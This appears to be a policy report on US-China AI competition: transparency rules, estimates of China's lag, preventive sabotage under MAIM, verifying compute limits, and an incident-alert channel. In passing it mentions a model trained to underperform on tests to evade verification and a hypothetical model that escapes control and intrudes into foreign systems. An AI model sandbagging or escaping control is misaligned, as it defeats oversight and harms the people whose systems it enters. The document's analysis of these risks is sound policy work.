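Confidentiality rules limit what the Commission can ask for and pass on. Under Article 78 of the Act, authorities may request only information that is "strictly necessary" for their work. Tran objects that the law does not define the phrase and that companies can claim trade secrets with very little proof, which could delay enforcement.

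China's rules, by contrast, grew out of concern about political content. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes lists of approved services and short descriptions of algorithms, but not the assessments. The rules don't apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

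| Rules | Who receives the information | What the public sees | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Trade secrets, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal models |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | The public and a state office | Safety frameworks | Trade secrets and other redacted material |
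| **EU AI Act and code of practice** | The Commission's AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model | Summaries of training data and, for signatories, of safety reports | Technical documentation and full safety reports |
| **China's filing rules** | The Cyberspace Administration | Lists of approved services and short descriptions of algorithms | Security assessments |

Under these rules, each government learns more about companies on its own territory than its rivals do. The Chinese government can read a safety framework published in California but not the confidential summaries about internal models, and the US government can read a list of approved Chinese chatbots but not the assessments of them. Europe is the exception, because the AI Act gives it rights over foreign developers that sell there.

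### Europe's rights and its dependence

The European Union's position is unusual because most of the frontier models it wants to understand belong to foreign companies. It therefore has more to find out than the United States or China. It also has less to hide, since its best-known developer, Mistral, publishes the weights of many of its models. The EU's strongest source of leverage is its market, because a developer that wants European customers must answer the Commission's questions. A developer that keeps a model off that market largely avoids them.

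On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported the decision as a "wake-up call". *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the order also cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Some companies that had tested an earlier preview of Mythos kept their access to it, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco.

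By late June Washington had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). ENISA had to wait until September. On 10 September an EU spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the agency had received the model and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) noted that this was three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners.

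European authorities got access to the restricted model through negotiation, after waiting three months. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention any legal power. He added that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Three months is a long wait for a model that can find security flaws, because anyone else who has it can use it in the meantime to look for flaws in European systems.

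Dependence also exposes information about Europe to the companies it relies on. A ministry that uses an American model sends its questions to an American company, unless it has arranged to run the model on its own machines. Those questions could reveal what worries the ministry. It can avoid this by running an open-weight model itself, but many of the best open models come from China, and Beijing may in future decide which of them its companies can release.

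### What governments know about their own labs

A government may know little more about the internal models of its own country's companies than a foreign rival does. In 2025 Delaney and Acharya described American policymakers as "flying blind" because they could not track what companies had developed in private. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested some models before release, but only when companies agreed.

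The US government now sees more of leading AI models, though outsiders cannot tell how much. It was one of roughly 200 organisations that received the preview of Mythos. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the government then forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

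The administration has refused to release information about the framework, The Information reported in November 2026. Foreign governments therefore do not know which models American officials have examined, what they tested for or what they found. Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington has early use of every frontier model, while American officials may have seen only the models that companies brought them. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, the 30-day period means the government might see it only in the last month.

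Chinese officials have more power over their companies, but do not necessarily understand them better. ChinaTalk reports that developers talk regularly and informally with regulators, but that the government does not seem to check whether new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. One of its writers worries that everyone qualified to brief the leadership also has a stake in the AI race. Soviet leaders had a similar problem in the early 1970s, when a scientist who wanted money for his own field told them about American biology.

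When an American lab has told nobody about a model, neither Washington nor Beijing knows whether it exists. But Chinese officials who hear a rumour about the model will probably assume that the White House knows about it, because a Chinese company would find it risky to hide one from Beijing. A president who has not heard of the model cannot explain it, and Chinese officials might take an honest denial for a lie. Reagan had a similar problem during Able Archer, when he could not explain the exercise to Moscow because he had not heard of the Soviet alert.

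## How misjudged AI progress could speed a race or start a crisis

Officials who cannot see inside a rival's laboratories have to estimate who is ahead and by how much. Recent estimates of the American lead over China in AI range from about two to nine months, and some analysts measure the gap in test scores instead. A government that believes the wrong figure could cut corners on safety, sabotage a rival's work or misjudge its chances in a war.

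### Estimates of the American lead

The usual way to measure China's lag is to count the months between the release of a new Chinese model and that of the older American model it matches. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this using an index that combines many tests. It found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

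The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, but it seemed only two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek itself reported. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public, so their questions were unlikely to be in the model's training data. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged a new model from the Beijing company Z.ai to be level with one that OpenAI had released six months before it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found smaller gaps in hacking skills, as Clark (2026) also reports in *Import AI 465*.

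Other estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI come from people with a stake in the answer. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, gave one in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The policy heads of Anthropic and OpenAI gave theirs in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Three 2026 articles give scores in percentages. They are Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance*, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US*. Most recently, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

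| Date | Source | Chinese models behind by | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To December 2025** | Epoch AI | 7 months on average | Index of many tests |
| **April 2026** | Stanford AI Index, in Caixin Global | 2.7% | Scores of the top models |
| **May 2026** | CAISI | 8 months | Nine tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| **June 2026** | Sacks, in Axios | 6–9 months | Personal judgement |
| **June 2026** | Bloomberg Intelligence, in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | 6%, down from 9% in May | Scores of the top models |
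| **July 2026** | CAISI | 6 months | Nine tests of GLM-5.2 |
| **July 2026** | AISI | 4–7 months | Hacking tests, open models against closed ones |
| **Summer 2026** | Anthropic and OpenAI, in the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast | 6–9 months; about 6 | Company judgement |
| **October 2026** | China Daily | About 3% | Scores of the top models |

### Why the estimates disagree

A gap of 3 per cent and a gap of eight months can describe the same two models. CAISI rates models on a scale where each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a rating of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the odds ratio is

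$$10^{(1260-800)/400} \approx 14.$$

GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, but it can lead by at most three percentage points on a task that the DeepSeek model solves 97% of the time. Easy tests therefore make the two countries look nearly equal. In CAISI's results, the DeepSeek model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one set of school mathematics problems, but they scored 44% and 78% on a private programming test.

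The choice of tests matters just as much. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found that it trailed the best American models in cyberattack tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit a browser component, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20.

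Chip counts suggest a much larger gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that tighter export controls would give the United States about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the compute behind the best models grew fivefold a year, that advantage would equal a lead of about 18 months. Chinese labs are less far behind than that, partly because their methods are efficient and some of them use smuggled chips or rent computers abroad. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's policy head, thinks the American lead would be about 18 months without distillation. Anthropic wants stricter controls on both chips and distillation, so his figure also supports its lobbying.

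None of these tests covers internal models. If the measured gap is six months, but American labs hold their best models back for six months and Chinese labs for one, the real gap is eleven months. If those delays were reversed, it would be one month. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have excellent private models, and that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise.

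A lead of a given number of months also means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. By Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's figures, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, so on that measure six months now brings as much improvement as three and a half years used to. Anyone who measures the gap only in months could therefore miss that the gap in ability is growing.

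European models rarely feature in these comparisons. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, below DeepSeek's R1 from January (139) and OpenAI's o3 from April (147). European governments therefore have a smaller part in the frontier race, but an American or Chinese mistake about it would also affect them.

### The DeepSeek surprise

The release of DeepSeek's R1 on 20 January 2025 is the clearest observed case of Americans changing their minds about Chinese AI. Many had assumed that Chinese companies mostly imitated American ones and that a frontier model needed enormous amounts of compute. DeepSeek reported that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests and cost far less to develop than American models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that shares in American technology companies lost about $1 trillion.

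Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise at DeepSeek, although there had been warning signs. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* points out that Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023 and that private analysts had written about it. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot in the autumn of 2024. Much of the evidence was in print, so spies were not essential, but somebody had to recognise its importance. The essay recommends that American intelligence agencies pay more attention to commercial technology and talk more freely to companies.

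The US policy response was inconsistent. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call. In April 2025 his administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, but it reversed that decision in the summer and later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under conditions. The administration had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on the day of R1's release, a week before the market fell, so that decision cannot have been a reaction to the surprise.

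Later tests made DeepSeek's models look less impressive than they had at first. In September 2025, CAISI found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. By then, eight months had passed, enough time that a mistaken belief could influence budgets and laws.

### The reaction to GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, the same month that Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. The model was probably the best open-weight model in the world at the time. Admirers in Silicon Valley said it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at tasks that require a model to work on its own, and Z.ai placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But three weeks after the release, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 still trailed Opus 4.8 on CAISI's private programming test, scoring 42% to Opus 4.8's 61%.

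Four days before GLM-5.2 was released, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and officials were already debating how to make them available again when the Chinese model appeared. They relaxed the order within weeks, but because the debate had started earlier, the timing alone does not show that GLM-5.2 changed their minds. In late July, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, still described American policy as being at a crossroads.

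The clearest change was that governments tested Chinese models faster. The first official assessment of Kimi K3 appeared one week after the model's release. Faster testing limits how long an exaggerated claim can go unanswered, but it works only for released models.

### When a state overestimates its rival and cuts safety

A leader in AI that wrongly believes its rival is close may give up precautions it has time to keep. This makes AI more dangerous only if the leader cares about losing, skipping precautions saves useful time, and the leader discovers its mistake too late.

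So far, the effect on safety has been shown only in models. In the highly decisive example based on work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a leader with an advantage of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.49 if it knows about the advantage, but 0.20 if it thinks the two sides are even. The mistake raises its own risk of causing a disaster, if it wins, from 51% to 80%, although the rival has not changed.

There is evidence that fear of China influences the American debate about AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the Trump administration and other critics of regulation cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as the most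 competent people. Anthropic also expects a close race to push companies to release models before testing them properly. But speeches and strategy papers do not establish that any lab has skipped a test because it overestimated a Chinese lab.

A country that knows it is ahead does not necessarily become more careful either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead so that it could use some of it to work on safety. In September 2026 Trump said the United States was leading China and played down calls to slow AI development. Rendall and colleagues doubt that his administration would use a lead as Aschenbrenner hoped. The administration's behaviour resembles Kennedy's after the missile gap, when he continued the build-up despite proof of American superiority.

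Some people may also gain from an exaggerated threat. Much of the lobbying about a Chinese race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, comes from the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. They add that some of the lobbyists probably believe what they say. American chip sales to China also suggest that the US government does not always act as if it were in a desperate race.

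### When a state fears a hidden leap

The most dangerous mistake might concern a sudden advance inside a rival's laboratory. A model that is good at AI research could help build a better one, which could help build a better one still. If this process ran quickly, a lead of a few months might become a decisive advantage, and a state that feared this might attack first. The argument needs five premises:

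| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| AI can speed up its own development | Observed at Anthropic, where METR found that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before |
| The process could produce a sudden, very large leap | Conjectured |
| The leap would give one state a decisive military advantage | Conjectured and disputed |
| A rival would suspect the leap in time | Conjectured; DeepSeek showed that a public advance can surprise officials |
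| Attack would stop the programme at an acceptable cost | Modelled in general, conjectured for AI |

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose turning this danger into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that if one state reached superintelligence alone, it could either dominate the others or lose control of the AI and harm everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close, and a state that expected sabotage would have little reason to try.

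A state could sabotage a rival's AI development in escalating steps. It would begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of its data centres. Bombing the data centres would be among the last steps. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain these steps to each other in advance, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

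Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that deterring a rival's AI development by threatening sabotage requires each side to see how far the other has got. If a state notices a rival's leap too late, sabotage fails. If it mistakes ordinary progress for a leap, it attacks a rival that has kept within the limits, teaching that rival that restraint does not protect it.

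The condition from Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive attack shows where mistakes are most likely. A state attacks when $\pi G > C$, where $\pi$ is its suspicion, $G$ is what it would lose if the rival succeeded, and $C$ is the cost of attacking, here including retaliation. With $G = 0.4$ and invented costs, and assuming that every attack works, the thresholds are:

| Response | Cost | Suspicion needed |
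|---|---|---|
| **Secret sabotage** | 0.02 | 5% |
| **Open cyberattack** | 0.2 | 50% |
| **Missile strike on data centres** | 1 | Never worthwhile |

Suppose that the chance of a hidden leap is 5%, and that spies raise the alarm 80% of the time when there is a leap and 10% of the time when there isn't. After an alarm, the chance of a real leap is about 30%. That is too low to justify an open cyberattack but more than enough to justify secret sabotage, even though about 70% of the alarms would be false. MAIM might therefore deter bombing while encouraging a good deal of mistaken sabotage. The risk of a missile strike returns if a state believes that the leap would let its rival disarm it. If $G$ were 2, a strike would be worthwhile once the chance of a real leap exceeded 50%.

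Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest two ways for states to observe each other's AI projects. The first is espionage, which is easier against a large company than against a military bunker. Frontier projects employ many people and need enormous data centres, so a state could hardly hide one completely. The second is AI-assisted inspection to confirm that a project keeps to agreed limits without exposing its secrets.

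Espionage would help most with facts that somebody in the laboratory knows, but Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what the internal evidence showed about their rate of progress. A spy who copied all of it might be just as unsure, and a nervous government could read the same documents as proof of a sudden advance. This problem is more serious than any one company's secrecy. It suggests that a workable red line would have to be based on something easier to measure, such as the compute used in a training run, though even that could miss an advance in methods, as DeepSeek's efficiency showed.

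Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and might do so again if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A race could make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

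### When both sides expect to win

Two states might also fight because they disagree about what AI is worth in battle. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be each side's estimate of its own chance of winning. In Fearon's bargaining model, no division of the prize satisfies both when

$$p_A + p_B - 1 > c_A + c_B.$$

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. War would do 0.1 in damage to each side, and each privately believes that its AI gives it a 65% chance of winning. Both expect to get 0.55 from fighting, and no division of the prize can give both that much. If the damage is 0.2 each, both expect 0.45, and they can still agree on a division.

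Rendall and colleagues think that AI could encourage such disagreements because nobody can count it the way they count missiles, and tests of its abilities are often imprecise. A secret cyberattack could make matters worse, because one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. The rival could not reveal the breach as a deterrent, because the victim would then fix the vulnerability.

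This mechanism is conjecture so far, and the logic has two weak points. First, as Fey and Ramsay argue, each side should become less confident when it sees that the other is also willing to fight. Second, war between nuclear powers could be so destructive that even extreme optimism would leave room for a deal, unless both sides expected the war to stay limited. Demonstrations of AI can also make a rival less optimistic. According to Anthropic, after it announced Mythos Preview, one Chinese security analyst wrote that "the other side has suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". One analyst's remark is weak evidence of Beijing's views, but it does not suggest overconfidence.

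### Reasons to think the danger is overstated

Advances in AI spread quickly through staff changing jobs, theft and open weights. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. A state that expects to catch up within months has less reason to attack. But a close race is itself dangerous when winning would be highly decisive. Chinese labs are also starting to keep their best models private, according to Anthropic.

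Armed forces may also be slow to benefit. Sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement, production and training before they change anything. Anthropic, however, claims that a government could put a new ability into the field "in weeks, not years". Both could be right about different weapons. An agency can use a model that finds software flaws as soon as it has the weights and enough chips, but a fleet of drones still has to be built.

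In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would overturn nuclear deterrence. Some writers fear that it could find every submarine and mobile missile, or build a perfect missile defence. He replies that the threatened state could take countermeasures that would be very hard to overcome. If he is right, $G$ in the preventive attack model is smaller, because a rival's leap in AI would not leave a state defenceless. Rendall and colleagues answer that leaders who wrongly feared being disarmed could still be quick to fire in a crisis. Their point is convincing, but it implies that a government could reduce the danger by understanding how well its own forces would survive.

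Sarah Kreps argues in *Racing Toward Clarity* (2025) that faster development of AGI could make relations between rivals more stable. One possible reason, which Rendall and colleagues mention, is that AGI might be less prone than people to the errors and emotions that cause misjudgement. Faster progress could also shorten the period in which governments have to guess what the technology can do. But it would give them less time to adjust to what they learned, and better information does not always reduce tension. The end of the missile gap, for example, probably contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

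Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race and should share AI safety research even with rivals. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues worry most that racing states would lose control of a superintelligence, which even full knowledge of the other side would not prevent.

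Rendall and colleagues' case depends partly on their judgement of China's intentions. They see no sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is racing to build superintelligence, and they see far less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. China could still have a secret programme, as the Soviet Union did for biological weapons. But Americans could also wrongly conclude that China is racing, and Rendall and colleagues warn that if they keep insisting on this, China may feel compelled to race.

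## Verification and incident warnings between AI powers

An American or Chinese promise not to race would calm the other side only if that side could check it. Checking means looking into companies and data centres that hold many other secrets, so the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control applies to AI too. Researchers are trying to design a computing equivalent of the INF Treaty's X-ray sensor. The American and Chinese governments have begun with a more modest step, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

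### What a rival would need to see

Five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from China and the West. It examines how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody could check. Unlike a promise to develop AI responsibly, which nobody can check, a promise to carry out no training run above an agreed size is at least either true or false. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would limit training in this way, to prevent the premature development of superintelligence.

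Even such a narrow promise is hard to check without exposing other work, because the same data centre may be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions and run software for the armed forces.

| What a state claims | What a rival would want to see | Secrets in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| **Its list of data centres is complete** | Sites, power supplies and chip purchases | Targets for sabotage, suppliers of smuggled chips |
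| **A training run had the declared size** | Records of the run | Training methods and weights |
| **Its other chips were serving customers** | What those chips were computing | Customers' data and military work |
| **A finished model lacks a dangerous ability** | The model's answers to tests | Weaknesses in its safeguards |

A model's weights are the most sensitive of these secrets because anyone who copies them has the model, whereas a Soviet inspector could see an American missile without acquiring it.

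### From a declaration to a check

Suppose the two governments agree to limit each training run to $10^{26}$ computing operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. They would first have to define a run, because developers train a model in stages and a limit on the first stage alone would miss later improvements. They would also have to specify how to count a model trained on another model's answers.

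Each government then declares its data centres, the chips in them and its large training runs. The size of a run is

$$C = n \times r \times u \times t,$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $r$ is the number of operations each can do per second, $u$ is the share of that speed they reached and $t$ is the time in seconds. Take 20,000 chips that can each do $10^{15}$ operations per second and that worked for 100 days at 40% of full speed. They did about $6.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is within the limit. At full speed they could have done $1.7 \times 10^{26}$, which is well above it. An inspector who only counts the chips therefore can't tell whether the state complied.

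The developer's own records would answer the question, but it could falsify them. One possible check is to repeat parts of the training. As the run proceeds, the developer saves copies of the model and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it would no longer match if the developer altered the copy later. The inspector picks a few stretches of the run at random, and a secure computer that both sides trust repeats them and compares the results. If 5% of the stretches were false, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The inspector learns whether the results match and never sees the weights. (Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the two sides would have to agree on how close a match is close enough.)

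This procedure tests only the work that a state has declared. To check that the list of data centres is complete, the other side would have to compare it with satellite images, electricity supplies, chip sales and whatever its spies can learn. China might hesitate to provide a full list, because some of its labs use smuggled chips and the list could expose the smugglers.

The governments would also need a way to deal with mismatches, because a faulty machine and a false record could look the same at first. A government that treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement.

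### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

Oversight depends on people and institutions, with inspectors visiting sites, reading documents and interviewing staff. This is the most mature approach, since arms inspectors have worked this way for decades and METR has already examined confidential evidence at Anthropic. But inspectors remember what they see and could reveal it. METR had to accept heavy redactions even from a company in its own country, so a Chinese inspector could expect to see much less.

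Mathematical proof would protect secrets best, but it is the least ready for use on frontier training runs. It lets a developer show that a computation had some property, such as its size, without revealing the rest. Cryptographers can do this for small computations, but the proof usually takes far more computing power than the computation itself, which makes it impractical for a whole frontier training run. Rerunning random samples of the computation takes much less computing power and gives strong evidence, though not certainty.

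Methods for verifying infrastructure, meaning the chips, cables, buildings and power supplies that AI needs, vary most in maturity. Satellites can already show roughly how big a data centre is. Devices attached to servers or network cables could record how much the chips compute and nothing else, which would make them the closest equivalent of the INF sensor. Engineers would still have to build these devices, make them hard to tamper with and install them in very large numbers.

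Each government would also suspect that the other's devices were spying on it or hiding something. The problem may grow as China replaces American chips with its own. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Any device would then have to work with chips from two industries that distrust each other. Shih and colleagues therefore also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology both would trust.

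### How soon checks could work

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a more detailed assessment in 2025. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged whether states could verify different kinds of agreement at once, and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
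|---|---|---|
| **Share knowledge of AI risks** | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| **Share AI chips** | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| **Pool resources for a common goal** | Yes | Yes |
| **Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems** | No | Maybe |
| **Regulate what data centres compute** | No | Yes |
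| **Regulate AI weapons** | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on training runs belongs in the row on regulating data centres. Harack and colleagues think states could verify such rules by installing simple verification hardware in data centres and sharing a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. The hardware would collect evidence, and the shared data centre would analyse it without revealing it to either government. Neither the hardware nor the shared data centre exists yet on the necessary scale.

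The estimate is more robust than it might seem, because Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that methods improve quickly, and that armies and spy agencies use AI for work that treaties must still cover. But none of these assumptions is about whether governments want an agreement, and the five years start only when a serious effort begins. AI can change a great deal in that time, since ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026.

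States could still cheat under any of these schemes. They might have undeclared chips, do forbidden work at secret military sites, or misdescribe what their computers were doing. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests. Verification can't rule all this out, but it only needs to catch violations large enough to matter. A run slightly above the limit would matter as little as a few hidden tons on a battleship did in the 1920s. A run ten times the limit would be harder to hide, because it would need many more chips, much more electricity and more people who might talk.

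Improvements in software are a harder problem for limits on compute. Suppose that every year they triple what a developer can get from each operation. After two years, a run at the limit of $10^{26}$ operations would achieve what would have taken $9 \times 10^{26}$ at the start. To keep the most capable models at the same level, the governments would have to lower the limit to about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, which many more data centres could exceed.

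Harack and colleagues answer this by designing their scheme to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Governments could also lower the limit on a set schedule and test finished models. Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous research too, but research depends largely on people and ideas, which are much harder to monitor than chips. A fixed limit would therefore go out of date, perhaps within months if progress stayed as fast as it was in 2026. It could still slow developers down, because they need a great deal of compute to try out new methods.

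### The official talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments have not agreed to verify anything. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement. The Next Web reported that the governments had not said publicly what the guardrails would cover, and that the meeting produced no schedule, working group or signed text.

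On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept. Four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Including AI in the trade consultations gave the talks senior attention, but it also meant that a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

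Trump received Xi in Washington the same week, and the two governments then announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were almost identical, but the United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026". The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, while the Chinese statement kept "AI". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, though Wu (2026) noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the Chinese statement gave few details.

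In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, which was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

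It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview mentions neither a round of the dialogue nor the incident channel. A caption on Gilad Abiri's 24 November column in Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. The governments may have counted the discussion in Shenzhen as the November round, but if so, the only known results are undefined guardrails and a promise about military AI.

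The promise to keep humans in charge of military AI is broader than the November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed to build on. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the promise would work. It would also be very hard to verify, because a missile looks the same from outside whether the decision to launch it came from an officer or a computer.

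### When to send a warning, and whether anyone would believe it

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in October that the negotiators had run short of time in September and had left the specifics for November. It called for the two sides to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, and to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include and what consequences a side would face for failing to report.

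The threshold matters because warnings are costly to the sender. Suppose an American model gets out of control and breaks into Chinese computers. Reporting it costs Washington $K$ in embarrassment and exposed secrets. If Washington stays silent, there is a probability $m$ that Beijing discovers the intrusion and takes it for an attack, which would cost Washington $L$. Reporting pays when

$$mL > K.$$

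With $L = 100$ and $K = 5$, Washington should report if $m$ is above 5%. If $K$ is 20, it can rationally keep quiet as long as $m$ is no higher than 20%. A promise to keep reports confidential would lower $K$ and so produce more warnings. But an agreed threshold that was too low would produce so many trivial alerts that officials might stop reading them.

A government also cannot warn of an incident it hasn't heard about. Even New York's law will give companies 72 hours to report an incident, and malicious software can spread around the world in less time than that. The channel would therefore need a much faster link between American companies and the federal officials who staff it.

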